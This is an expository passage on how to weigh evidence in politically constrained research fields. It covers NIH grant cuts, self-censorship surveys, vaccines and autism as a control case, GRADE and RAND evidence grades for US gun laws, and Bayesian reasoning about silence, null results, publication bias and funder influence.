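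Other counts are higher. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports more than 3,800 grants and about $3 billion, but this includes National Science Foundation grants and grants that the government froze without terminating. A federal judge's order also restored about 2,000 NIH grants, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s NIH Slashed Research on Chronic Diseases in 2025* (2026). A model that quotes one of these numbers should state what the number counts and as of what date.

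The cuts hit some subjects much harder than others. Nearly 800 early terminations eliminated large parts of the funding for entire fields, according to a *Nature* analysis described in Scientific American's *The Science Fields and State Hit Hardest by Trump NIH Cuts*. But only 3.5% of NIH-funded clinical trials (383 of 11,008) lost funding between February and August 2025, according to AONL's *Thousands affected by cuts to NIH-funded clinical trials* (2025). Infectious disease trials were the largest group among those 383. It is fair to call some of these subjects politically constrained, but not American medical research in general.

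The terminations are also easy to confuse with a wider drop in new grants. The share of applications that won a research project grant fell from 19% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, although NIH spent a similar amount overall. Applications rose by 13%, which would have lowered the success rate to about 17% even if NIH had made as many awards as before. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from a new policy of paying for more grants in full at the start, instead of year by year. Setting aside five years of money for one project leaves less for others. That policy is also a political choice, but it makes funding harder to get for lung-cancer researchers as well as for people whose subjects the administration dislikes.

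Funding then tightened further. By 6 March 2026, NIH had made 767 new and competitively renewed awards for the fiscal year, down from 2,630 by the same date a year earlier, according to Grant Witness' *NIH Funding Curves*. Congress had formally restored much of the money, but Michigan Public reported in May that it was reaching scientists slowly (*Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science*, 2026).

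Few of today's evidence gaps can be the result of these cuts, though. A five-year study that lost its grant in 2025 might not have reported until 2028, so its loss can't explain why the answer was unknown in 2024. The main exceptions are trials that were close to finishing. In a few years the cancellations will be a more plausible explanation for missing evidence, and researchers will be able to test it by comparing papers on the targeted subjects with papers on similar subjects that kept their funding.

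### Pressure from inside universities

Colleagues can also discourage research, but they rarely do it through written rules, so the best evidence comes from surveys. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark, Lu and colleagues interviewed 41 professors in 2021 and then surveyed 470 about ten conclusions that many psychologists consider taboo. One was that bias is not the main reason women are under-represented in science and engineering. For each of the ten, some professors were completely certain it was true and others completely certain it was false.

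Professors who were more confident that the taboo conclusions were true also reported more self-censorship. If that is right, anyone who judges psychologists' opinions by their public statements will underestimate support for those conclusions. The conclusions could still be false, since the professors who keep quiet could be wrong.

Slightly more than 10% of invited professors took part in the survey, according to PsyPost. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, or frightened people may have stayed away, so the bias could go in either direction. The survey measured what professors say they hold back. It didn't count studies that nobody ran or compare the field with one that has fewer taboos. Clark told Times Higher Education that many professors had confided in her about growing self-censorship, but one survey can't show whether it is growing.

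Restrictions on genetic data are easier to document. The behavioural geneticist James Lee wrote in *City Journal* in 2022 that NIH was refusing access to parts of its large genetic database for research on intelligence and education, on the grounds that such work could stigmatise people. Some limits are less political, because people who donated their DNA to study a disease may not have agreed to other uses. A model would need evidence of which reason applied to a particular dataset before calling the refusal political.

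Researchers have found other data for at least part of this work. Okbay and colleagues (2022) studied genetic associations with years of schooling using DNA from about three million people, much of it from the company 23andMe and from UK Biobank, a British research database. Everyone in their main analysis had European ancestry, so a large gap remains for other people. NIH's refusals didn't stop the work, though they may have slowed or narrowed it.

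### A control case: vaccines and autism

The checks are useful only if some claims of suppression fail them, and this one should. People who believe that vaccines cause autism often say that the authorities buried the evidence. In November 2025 the CDC, by then under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-time vaccine critic, revised a page on its website to accuse health authorities of having ignored studies that supported a link.

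Many scientists have studied whether vaccines cause autism, and no law or budget rule comparable to the Dickey Amendment stopped them. *Vaccines are not associated with autism* (Taylor, Swerdfeger and Eslick, 2014) pooled studies that had followed more than 1.25 million children, and found no association. Hardly any other suspected cause of autism has had as much attention, so it is hard to think of a benchmark that would make the research look scarce. The timing check cannot be applied because there was no ban to lift.

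Much of the best evidence also comes from outside the United States. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the vaccine were diagnosed with autism at a 7% lower rate than those who hadn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% lower to 2% higher. A large increase in risk is very hard to reconcile with that interval. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Danish health ministry paid for the study, so a cover-up at the CDC wouldn't explain the result.

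Some other infant vaccines have had fewer studies of their own than the measles vaccine, but a shortage of studies on one vaccine isn't evidence that anyone suppressed them. Researchers have also kept investigating narrower questions about vaccines. In 2025 another Danish team studied the aluminium in childhood vaccines, using records of about 1.2 million children, and found no increase in autism.

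In March 2025 NIH began cancelling grants for studies of why people hesitate to get vaccinated. This documented restriction is close to this subject, but it affected different research.

### Two accounts of missing knowledge

The historian Robert Proctor popularised the term "agnotology" for the study of ignorance and edited a book of that name with Londa Schiebinger in 2008. He distinguishes three kinds of ignorance: gaps nobody has filled yet, gaps left because people chose to study something else, and gaps someone created on purpose. His main example of the third is the tobacco industry, which spent decades persuading the public that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven.

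Tobacco companies funded research on other possible causes of cancer and kept calling for more studies. The benchmark check would miss this kind of interference because there would be plenty of papers. Calling for more research can itself be a political tactic, so a model that does it on every disputed subject could help whoever benefits from delay.

Sociologists have a different term, "undone science", which Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use for research that goes unfunded or ignored although social movements or civic groups think it worth doing. Their paper, *Undone Science*, describes people living beside refineries and chemical plants who took quick air samples when the smell was bad. Regulators judged the air by averages over much longer periods, so there was no accepted standard for what a short burst of pollution might do to the neighbours' health. This gap could appear without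 anyone hiding anything, because the people who set the research agenda were asking a different question.

Critics usually object that both ideas give everyone an excuse. If studies support a claim, its supporters cite them, and if none do, they say powerful people prevented the research. Campaigners against vaccines can appeal to undone science as easily as campaigners against pollution can.

The checks make it much harder to use politics as an excuse for missing evidence, because they require a rule with a date, a comparison and a search for work done elsewhere. The claim that politics held back research on vaccines and autism fails nearly all of them. The same claim about stem cells passes for a few years in the early 2000s but mostly fails after that.

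These checks can't rule out bias entirely, because somebody still has to choose the benchmark, and a determined person will choose a convenient one. They are also better at detecting legal restrictions than fear of colleagues. In the United States, conservatives were behind many of the best-known legal restrictions on research, including those on guns and embryonic stem cells, while complaints about pressure inside universities often come from people who think their colleagues are too left-wing. A model that treated "no written rule" as "no constraint" would therefore tend to give more weight to one side's complaints than the other's. When the only evidence is a survey, it would be more accurate to say that the pressure is plausible but nobody knows how much research it prevented.

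The table applies the checks to each field. The last column contains judgements, since nobody can observe how a field would have developed without political constraints.

| Field | Documented restriction? | Low against a fair benchmark? | Changed with the rule? | Studied elsewhere or with other money? | Settled by now without the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of US gun laws | Yes, from 1996 | Probably, though deaths are a rough benchmark | Partly; recovery began before the new money | Some private and state money | Some questions, but probably not most |
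| Human embryonic stem cells | Yes, 2001–2009, and a pause on new lines in 2026 | Yes, in 2001–2003 | Yes, but output recovered before the rule ended | Yes, widely | Probably not; most of the lost ground was regained |
| Medical cannabis | Yes, from 1970; partly eased in 2026 | Probably, for benefits more than harms | Too early to tell | Yes, but rarely on US dispensary products | Some questions |
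| Subjects of cancelled NIH grants | Yes, from 2025 | Yes in grants; too early for papers | Grants fell at once; too early for papers | Too early to tell | Rarely, because most studies would still be running |
| Taboo conclusions in psychology | Survey reports, no written rule | Unknown | No dated rule to test | Unknown | Unknown |
| Genetics of education | Yes, by Lee's account of NIH data | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, with company and British data | Probably not |
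| Measles vaccine and autism | No | No | No rule to test | Yes, in very large studies | Already settled: no link found |

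## How to grade the studies that exist

Even when we know why a field has few studies, we still have to judge how good they are. Reviewers summarise the strength of a body of studies with a label called an evidence grade. An AI model answering questions about gun laws will come across at least two sets of these labels: GRADE, which comes from medicine, and the scale RAND devised for gun policy. Both include the grade "moderate", but with quite different meanings.

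### GRADE, the medical scale

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. An international group of doctors and methodologists began developing it in 2000, and many organizations now use it, including the World Health Organization. Reviewers grade each outcome separately, so the evidence on one drug could be graded high for lowering blood pressure and low for preventing strokes.

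| GRADE level | What the reviewers believe |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may well be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts with a high grade. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, starts with a low grade because the results may be confounded. People who got the treatment may differ from those who didn't in some way that also affects the outcome.

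Reviewers then move the grade down, by one level or sometimes two, for any of these problems:

- flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that differ from study to study without a good explanation
- studies of different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- estimates too imprecise to be much use
- signs that researchers left unwelcome results unpublished

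Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence. They add one level if the effect at least doubles or halves the risk, and two if it changes the risk about fivefold. They can also add a level if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely confounding would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Observational evidence can therefore reach the top. Nobody has randomised people to smoke for thirty years, but smokers get lung cancer at more than ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers get it more often than light ones. (Under newer guidance, reviewers who use a special tool for judging bias can start observational studies at high. They then usually take off two levels for confounding, which leads back to low.)

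### RAND's scale

RAND publishes its gun-policy review as *The Science of Gun Policy*. (The NRA-ILA article discussed earlier has the same title.) The reviewers begin by discarding studies that show only a correlation at one point in time. If states with a waiting period had fewer suicides in 2015 than states without one, the law might be the reason, but so might any other difference between the states. RAND's first edition (2018) states that reviewers excluded studies for their methods and never for their findings. They graded the remaining studies by these criteria:

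| RAND grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No studies | No study that met the standards examined this effect |
| Inconclusive | Comparably rigorous studies disagree, or a single study found only an uncertain or suggestive effect |
| Limited | At least one study without serious methodological problems found a significant effect, even if others found only uncertain or suggestive ones |
| Moderate | At least two studies found significant effects in the same direction, and no study with comparable or strong methods contradicted them |
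| Supportive | Three or more studies, drawing on two or more separate data sets, point the same way with results that are at least suggestive; or a rigorous experiment found the effect |

A "suggestive" result misses the usual 5% threshold for significance, but chance alone would produce one that large less than 20% of the time.

Stand-your-ground laws let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat. By the criteria above, the evidence on whether these laws affect justifiable homicides by private citizens, a rough measure of armed self-defence, is inconclusive. TheGunMag, the Second Amendment Foundation's magazine, quotes RAND's account of three studies on this question. Two had critical methodological problems, and the third, stronger study found uncertain effects.

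Under these criteria, one significant result can raise a law's grade from "inconclusive" to "limited", so laws that are studied more have more chances to move up. If ten independent studies test a law that has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one result will be significant. Three suggestive results can also earn the top grade, even if none is significant. This can be defended because several weak studies that agree can add up to strong evidence, as the trials of clot-dissolving drugs did.

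RAND's criteria for "moderate" evidence also rule out contradictory studies of similar quality, but its criteria for "supportive" evidence don't mention them. RAND rates the evidence that stand-your-ground laws increase homicides as supportive. *No Retreat*, which uses data from 1980 to 2018, found no strong relationship between these laws and crime. One such study doesn't overturn the grade, but it shows that researchers can reach different findings about an effect rated "supportive."

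RAND warns that its grades compare findings within gun-policy research and do not express absolute confidence in any of them. It calls the evidence on gun policy very limited compared with the evidence that smoking causes cancer. A grade of "supportive" means roughly that the evidence is as strong as any available on US gun laws.

### The 2026 grades

The fifth edition, published in January 2026, covers research from 1995 to the end of 2024. Most of the grades below come from Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026). The grades for magazine bans and homicide come from RAND's text as quoted in NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026).

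| Law | Effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Child-access prevention | Fewer firearm suicides, accidental shootings and firearm homicides among young people | Supportive |
| Stand-your-ground | More total and firearm homicides | Supportive |
| Shall-issue carry | More total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime | Supportive |
| Shall-issue carry | More assaults | Moderate |
| Waiting periods | Fewer firearm suicides and total homicides | Moderate |
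| Waiting periods | Fewer total suicides and firearm homicides | Limited |
| Red-flag | Fewer firearm suicides and total suicides | Limited |
| High-capacity magazine bans | Fewer mass shootings and deaths in them | Limited |
| High-capacity magazine bans | Any change in total or firearm homicides | Inconclusive |

Shall-issue laws require the authorities to issue a concealed-carry permit to anyone who meets basic criteria. The supportive grades for carry and stand-your-ground laws are not new. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) had already reported that both kinds of law increase firearm violence.

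The grades for waiting periods show why these labels shouldn't be read directly as probabilities. The evidence that waiting periods reduce total homicides is moderate, but the evidence that they reduce firearm homicides is only limited. If waiting periods prevent killings, they presumably do so mostly by preventing shootings, so it would be strange to be confident about the total and doubtful about the shootings. The grades differ because they describe which studies exist and what those studies found, and more of the good studies may have reported a clear result for all homicides than for firearm homicides.

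Defensive gun use has no row because there is so little research to grade. Researchers don't agree on how often it happens. The National Academies' *Firearms and Violence* (2005) cites an estimate of roughly 116,000 defensive uses a year, based on the government's crime victimisation survey. A rival estimate is 2.5 million, more than twenty times as many. According to The Trace (2022), RAND called the larger figure "not plausible" but thought the government's was probably too low. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts, for instance whether mentioning a gun during an argument is defensive use. When estimates differ this much, researchers have little hope of detecting a 5% change caused by a law.

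The grades will also go out of date. RAND describes the fifth edition as the last one scheduled, so an answer that cites it in 2028 will rely on a review of evidence up to 2024. The four-state study of red-flag laws described earlier appeared in January 2026, too late for the reviewers to consider. Another significant result could be enough to raise the grade for those laws' effect on firearm suicide to "moderate", if reviewers accepted its methods and found no comparable study against it. A model's answer can include this, as long as it doesn't present the new grade as RAND's.

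Other organisations use their own scales. County Health Rankings' *Extreme Risk Protection Order (ERPO) laws* calls red-flag laws a "suggested strategy" for preventing firearm suicide, which may sound weaker or stronger than "limited" depending on the reader. A grade is hard to interpret unless the answer names the scale.

### One law on both scales

On RAND's scale, the evidence that child-access prevention laws reduce firearm suicides among young people is "supportive", because at least three acceptable studies found effects in the same direction and they don't all depend on one data set.

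A GRADE panel would start at low certainty because the studies are observational. It would then find a serious reason to go lower in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*. This paper reports that earlier studies found similar reductions in suicides that gun-storage laws should hardly affect, including adolescent suicides without a gun. Something else in these states, such as better mental-health care, may have been lowering suicide in general.

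Suppose (with invented numbers) that after a state passes the law, adolescent firearm suicides fall by 15% relative to other states, and adolescent suicides by other means fall by 10%. If the other cause affected both kinds equally, firearm suicides would have fallen to 90% of their former level without the law. They fell to 85%, and 0.85 ÷ 0.90 is about 0.94, so the law's effect would still be a reduction of about 6%, but that is well under half of what the original study reported.

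The earlier studies found a similar reduction in adult firearm suicides. This is weaker evidence of confounding, because a gun locked away from a teenager also takes a parent longer to reach, so the laws might really prevent some adult suicides. The January 2026 red-flag study does better on this kind of check. According to Reduce the Risk's *Weill Cornell Medicine* (2026), firearm suicides fell after red-flag laws passed, while suicides by other means did not change.

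A strict panel might therefore downgrade the evidence on child-access laws to "very low." But Napoletano reports that the signal is strongest for laws about negligent storage, which apply before a child gets hold of the gun. A generous panel might treat that as a dose effect, with stricter laws working better, and raise the rating one level. The effect is unlikely to be large enough to justify raising it a second level. A rating of "low" seems most likely.

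The same studies can be rated "supportive" on RAND's scale and "low" on GRADE's without either set of reviewers making a mistake. RAND rates the evidence on child-access laws relative to the evidence on other gun laws, while GRADE panels use one standard for everything from statins to surgery. RAND also grades mainly the direction of an effect. A GRADE panel usually judges how close the estimate is to the truth, so it could be fairly sure that the laws prevent some suicides and still give a low grade because the number might be far off.

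RAND's scale and GRADE also treat agreement between studies differently. On RAND's scale, more studies with the same result can raise the rating. Under GRADE, disagreement lowers the rating but agreement alone doesn't raise it, because ten studies with the same confounding will all be wrong in the same way.

### Counting significant results

People sometimes skip grading and just count how many results were statistically significant. In 2022 the libertarian magazine *Reason* did this with RAND's review to argue that the research is "broadly useless". *A Lack of Reason about RAND* (Hughes, 2026) defends the review from a pro-gun-control perspective and relays a Twitter reply by Morral, who leads RAND's project.

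The *Reason* writers, Aaron Brown and Justin Monticello, began by claiming that RAND had examined 27,900 publications on gun control and found only 123, or 0.4%, good enough. But RAND's reviewers had searched for words such as "gun", which also turn up in studies of nail guns and of devices that fire particles. Morral counted only 357 publications relevant to the effects of gun policies, of which the reviewers accepted about a third.

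Brown and Monticello also counted 722 hypotheses in the accepted studies, and only 18 combinations of a law and an outcome that favoured gun control. They argued that chance would have produced more. But the two counts aren't comparable, because one combination can draw on many tests. Morral counted 651 separate tests in the studies, of which 163 were significant, compared with about 33 expected by chance alone.

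Morral's numbers make it hard to believe that the whole literature is noise, but they don't show that gun laws work. Tests within a study often use the same data, so they can all be wrong for the same reason. Journals may also prefer to publish significant results. Not all of the 163 results favour gun control. Hughes mentions at least 39 unfavourable ones, whereas *Reason* had found one and suspected researchers of suppressing the rest.

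Brown's best argument is about statistical power. He claims that before-and-after studies can detect an effect only if it is about three times as large as the normal yearly change in whatever they measure. Hughes replies that researchers have statistical methods for dealing with this. That reply seems too quick, because Murphy and Morral list low power among the field's basic problems. But if Brown is right, his own count is very weak evidence that the laws don't work. Studies with so little power would miss most real effects, so we would see few significant results even if many of the laws worked.

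NRA-ILA makes a related mistake with the federal ban on assault weapons and large magazines that ran from 1994 to 2004. It quotes a Justice Department-funded study that concluded the effects of renewing the ban were likely to be small and "perhaps too small for reliable measurement". That is a good reason to doubt that the ban would save many lives. But NRA-ILA then refers to the "observed inefficacy" of such bans, and nobody can observe the absence of an effect that would be too small to measure.

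### Should the standard be lower where politics blocked the research?

Evidence on almost any US gun law would have trouble getting above "low" on GRADE. States won't adopt gun laws at random, so the studies will be observational, and GRADE starts observational evidence at "low". The quickest way to raise the rating is a very large effect, and RAND's first edition explains why one is unlikely. Americans already own hundreds of millions of guns, and most of the laws in the review change only who can buy new ones, which ones they can buy, or how they can buy them.

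The economist Hadah, for example, estimates in a working paper that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides by 12%. This would be a big success for a fairly mild law, but GRADE reviewers look for a reduction closer to 50% before they raise a grade for effect size. (They might also worry about the paper's estimate of a 37% reduction among white people, who account for a large majority of US firearm suicides. A fall that steep should have lowered the total by much more than 12%, unless firearm suicides rose sharply among everyone else.) Small effects can still matter a great deal. RAND calculates that a 1% reduction in homicides would prevent more than 1,500 deaths over a decade.

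One can reasonably argue for a gentler standard in politically constrained fields. Some questions about guns could be studied with ordinary trials, but if legislators refuse to fund one, the evidence keeps its low grade, and they can cite that grade as a reason to do nothing. Raising the grade would remove this reward for blocking research. Legislators also have to choose between laws now, and giving the evidence on all of them a low grade doesn't help them much.

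The grade is supposed to indicate how wrong the existing estimates could be, and the reason for a shortage of studies doesn't change that. If better mental-health care explains half of the apparent effect of a gun-storage law, it does so regardless of how much Congress funded the field. Raising the grade to make up for missing trials amounts to guessing what they would have found. Such guesses can be wrong, as the long-delayed trial of cannabis for veterans showed when it found no clear benefit over placebo.

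A lower standard would also have to be available to everyone. Gun owners could point out that hardly anyone has studied defensive gun use and ask reviewers to accept the estimate of 2.5 million uses a year. Psychologists could ask for leniency on conclusions their colleagues consider taboo. Someone would have to decide how badly each field had suffered and how much credit it deserved, and political groups would compete to influence the grades.

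It is better to keep the same standard and deal with the unfairness in other ways. A model can give both kinds of grade, such as by saying that the evidence for child-access laws is among the strongest on any US gun law but would probably rate as low in medicine. It can also separate the evidence from the decision, as GRADE panels do when they grade the evidence and the strength of their recommendation separately. These panels sometimes strongly recommend a treatment on low-grade evidence when a patient's life is at risk. Legislators can likewise pass a low-cost law that might save lives without overstating the evidence for it.

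A strict standard of evidence favours one side when a default policy applies until the standard is met. In a debate in August 2026, Brown defended the proposition that all legal restrictions on adults possessing guns should go "until there is convincing evidence" that they reduce harm overall. An opponent could demand convincing evidence that looser carry laws are harmless before any state adopts one. Both demands would be hard to meet on the present evidence, so the outcome would depend on which side has to prove its case, and grading the studies cannot settle that.

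### Who paid for RAND's grades

Gun-rights groups also object that a funder who favours gun control paid for RAND's project. Williams makes this complaint for the Second Amendment Foundation in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND’s gun policy report*. The funder is Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold. Citing its tax filing for 2022, Williams writes that it paid RAND $2.8 million that year, including $1.7 million for gun research. RAND openly names Arnold Ventures as the project's supporter, so the dispute is about whether the money influenced the findings.

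RAND paid for the first edition itself, out of gifts from its supporters and its own income. In that edition, the reviewers already found supportive evidence that child-access laws reduce self-inflicted and accidental gun injuries among young people, and moderate evidence that stand-your-ground laws may increase homicides. The Arnolds' money can't explain those grades. NRA-ILA (2018) even described the criteria for including studies as "realistic" at the time.

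This check doesn't work for every grade, though. The "supportive" grade for the harms of shall-issue laws came after Arnold Ventures had taken over the funding. New studies may have justified that grade, but the first edition isn't evidence that they did.

Some findings are also unwelcome to supporters of gun control. According to the fifth edition, the evidence on how assault-weapon bans affect homicides and mass shootings is inconclusive. NRA-ILA warns its readers about the Arnold money, then calls this result "even more telling" because of it. That inference is fair, since a slanted review would be unlikely to slant against its funder, but it also makes the rest of the review harder to dismiss as biased by its funding.

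Critics can check much of RAND's work. RAND publishes its criteria and identifies the studies it used. *Development of the RAND State Firearm Law Database and Supporting Materials* (Hoch, Nabel and colleagues, 2026) describes its public database of state gun laws, which lets outsiders check whether RAND classified a law correctly. In 2018 RAND asked experts on these laws to report errors.

The critics' summaries need checking too. Williams lists a ban on concealed carry in all states among RAND's recommendations. Napoletano gives a much milder account, in which RAND notes that states can reduce the risks of permissive carry laws through training and safeguards.

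Other parts of the process require more trust in the reviewers. They decide by consensus whether a study's problems are "serious", and honest experts could disagree. The reviewers also choose which laws to review and which ones to treat as the same.

Someone who suspects the Arnolds of buying the grade on shall-issue laws could check it by reading the studies behind it. Whoever paid for it, the grade is wrong unless at least three sound studies found effects in the same direction, using two independent data sets.

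## How to set a probability when studies are few or selected

A grade describes the studies, but someone who asks whether a law works usually wants to know how likely it is to work. To answer, an AI model needs a starting probability and a rule for updating it as evidence comes in. In a politically constrained field, it also has to decide whether the politics should change the probability.

The reason studies are scarce mostly shouldn't change the probability. Someone who doesn't know whether a law works is equally uncertain whether Congress cut the funding or there were too few states to compare. But the reason does affect how much to infer when no study has reported an effect. That absence is strong evidence against an effect if several well-funded teams looked for one, but hardly any evidence if nobody had the money to look.

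### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for changing a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 60% is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, or three to two in favour. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the chance of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1.5 give a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%.

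The examples below use invented numbers. Each starts from 60% confidence that some law reduces deaths, and "false" means that the law has no effect.

### What silence is worth

Suppose nobody has published a finding that the law works. In an open field, where researchers have money and data, the chance that such a finding would have been published by now might be 0.9 if the law works and 0.1, from false positives, if it doesn't. (Two independent studies, each with power of about 0.7, would give roughly these figures.) The chance of seeing no such finding is therefore 0.1 if the law works and 0.9 if it doesn't, which gives a Bayes factor of one-ninth. A prior probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5, falls to about 14%, or odds of 0.17.

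In a restricted field, there might be only a 20% chance that anyone ran a study, and that study might have a power of 0.5. The chance of a published positive finding is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 if the law works and, with a 5% false positive rate, 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 if it doesn't. The chance of no such finding is 0.90 if the law works and 0.99 if it doesn't, a Bayes factor of 0.91. The absence of a published positive finding therefore lowers a 60% probability that the law works to about 58%.

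The same silence therefore lowers the probability by 46 percentage points in the open field and by two in the restricted one. The main legitimate use of the fact that politics held back the research is to cancel most of the reduction that silence would otherwise justify, but it doesn't raise the probability above 60%.

The motive for the restriction makes no difference to this calculation. If the study had been too difficult to run, instead of too controversial to fund, the chances would still be 0.10 and 0.01. What matters is whether a finding would have appeared, so it is worth checking that a restriction really did reduce the research. Anyone who wrongly believes that the authorities prevented research on vaccines and autism will shrug off the lack of a finding, when it should count heavily against a link. (In that case there is also something much stronger than silence, because researchers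 looked very hard and found no link.)

Some gun owners worry that safe-storage laws get people killed during break-ins. Hardly anyone has studied this, so the lack of a published finding is very weak evidence that the laws don't cause such deaths.

Philosophers disagree about what "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" means. Elliott Sober thinks it can't be literally true and must mean that absence of evidence is typically not *much* evidence of absence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, suggests it means that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence, because the chances needed to interpret it lack an objective basis.

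Both readings fit the restricted field. Silence there was very slight evidence, and the 20% chance that anyone ran a study was a guess. If that chance were 60%, silence would lower the probability to 52% instead of 58%. A model that relies on silence should therefore be able to give a rough estimate of how many people have looked.

### What a null result is worth

A null result, meaning one that isn't statistically significant, is stronger evidence against an effect when the study had a better chance of detecting one. With the usual 5% threshold, a study of a useless law gives a null result 95% of the time. If the law works and the study's power (its chance of detecting the effect) is 0.2, it gives a null result 80% of the time. The Bayes factor is then 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84, which lowers a 60% probability that the law works to about 56%. If the power is 0.8, the factor is 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21,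 which lowers the 60% to 24%.

Weak null results add up slowly. Five independent null results with power of 0.2 would lower a probability of 60% to 39%, and it would take about nine to lower it as much as a single null result with power of 0.8 would. Studies of gun laws are rarely independent, because many use the same states and the same death records.

A study's power depends on the size of the effect, since large effects are easier to detect than small ones. The same study might have a power of 0.8 if a law cuts suicides by a third, but 0.2 if it cuts them by 5%. A null result would then be good evidence against the larger effect but almost no evidence against the smaller one.

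In *Absence of Evidence*, Downey discusses research on social media, another politically charged subject. Analysts comparing countries found no statistical link between the spread of mobile internet or social media and changes in suicide or self-harm among boys or girls. They argued that a link would probably have appeared if social media were the sole or main cause of rising rates. Downey agrees that the result is evidence against the claim that social media is harmful, though perhaps not strong evidence. It counts most against the claim that social media is the main cause, because country-level data would be most likely to show a link if that were true.

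Lack of funding can weaken null results by forcing researchers to run small studies. But readers can usually estimate a study's power from its size and design without knowing why it was small.

### Results that never reach print

Suppose a study with power of 0.5 finds that the law works. If the law does work, the chance of that result was 0.5, and if it doesn't, the chance was 0.05. The Bayes factor is 10, which raises a prior probability of 60% to 94%.

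However, researchers and journals often leave null results unpublished. Suppose they publish every positive result but only a quarter of the null ones. If researchers ran 4,000 such studies of laws that work, they would get 2,000 positive results and 2,000 null ones. Only 500 of the null results would reach publication, so 80% of the 2,500 papers would be positive. If they ran 4,000 studies of laws that don't work, they would publish 200 positive papers and 950 null ones, so 17% would be positive.

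If someone picks a paper from this literature and it is positive, the Bayes factor is 0.80 ÷ 0.174, or about 4.6. That raises a probability of 60% to 87% instead of 94%. The paper is still good evidence, but less than half as strong as it appears.

(A reader who knew that exactly one team had studied the law could use the full factor of 10, because a positive result would certainly have been published. This is one reason to have public registers of planned studies, which show how many results are missing.)

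Published null results become more informative. In this literature, they make up 20% of papers on laws that work and 83% of papers on laws that don't. One published null result therefore lowers the probability that a law works from 60% to 27%. If every study were published, it would lower that probability only to 44%.

Political pressure could also work in the opposite direction. According to Harvard researcher David Hemenway, CDC officials feared Congress's reaction to any finding that guns harm public health. If only a quarter of the positive results on a gun-control law were published, along with all the null ones, a published null result would have a Bayes factor of 0.81 and lower a 60% probability only to 55%. A published positive result would have a Bayes factor of about 15.

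Congress is known to have cut off funding for gun research, which mostly stops studies from starting. That is a reason to discount the absence of studies as evidence against an effect, more than to discount published null results. Supporters of gun control could fairly discount those null results if positive ones had been suppressed, but they would need evidence of that.

### Funders who choose the methods

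Funders can slant a field without hiding anything. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors prescribed them widely because they believed the drugs prevented heart attacks, until a randomised trial reported in 1989 that they greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

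Researchers had disagreed about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard thought trials should measure whether patients died, which took years and cost a lot. Two other cardiologists, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the research that used the quicker measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

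Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the companies, so they didn't have to corrupt him. The companies' money made researchers like him more productive. These researchers wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and eventually even researchers without industry funding used their measure.

Holman and Bruner then simulated a community of 20 researchers who all want the truth. The researchers test a drug that succeeds 45% of the time against no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each uses a slightly different method, which may bias results for or against the drug, and updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of their contacts. Occasionally someone leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of a colleague, most often a productive one. A company pays for extra experiments by anyone whose method is biased enough in the drug's favor.

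The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the right answer. But the company had this effect only because the methods differed. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, Beyermann argues that rules on which drugs companies may sell limit this kind of influence by reducing the variety of methods.

In the simulation, an independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made the problem worse, because the company's money had helped make them productive. The funder did much better when it ignored company-funded work in deciding who deserved a grant.

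This matters when private money replaces public money. Social Science Space's *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (2019) reports that industry was paying for two-thirds of medical research worldwide by 2011. In US gun research, the replacement money came largely from foundations, which have no product to sell but can still prefer some methods over others where a field's methods differ.

When federal money for gun research returned after 2019, the researchers with the best publication records may have been those whom foundations and a few states had supported while it was scarce. Nobody seems to have shown that this slanted the findings. Critics could check by comparing the results of studies with similar designs but different funders.

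When studies share a method, there is also a limit to how much confidence their agreement can justify. Suppose there is a 10% chance that their method would always produce positive results, even for a useless law. Then, if the law is useless, the chance that every study is positive is at least 10%. The combined Bayes factor therefore can't exceed 10, and a prior probability of 60% can't rise above 94%, however many studies agree. If a model multiplied the Bayes factors from twenty such studies as though they were independent, its probability would be far too high.

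### Selection without funding any studies

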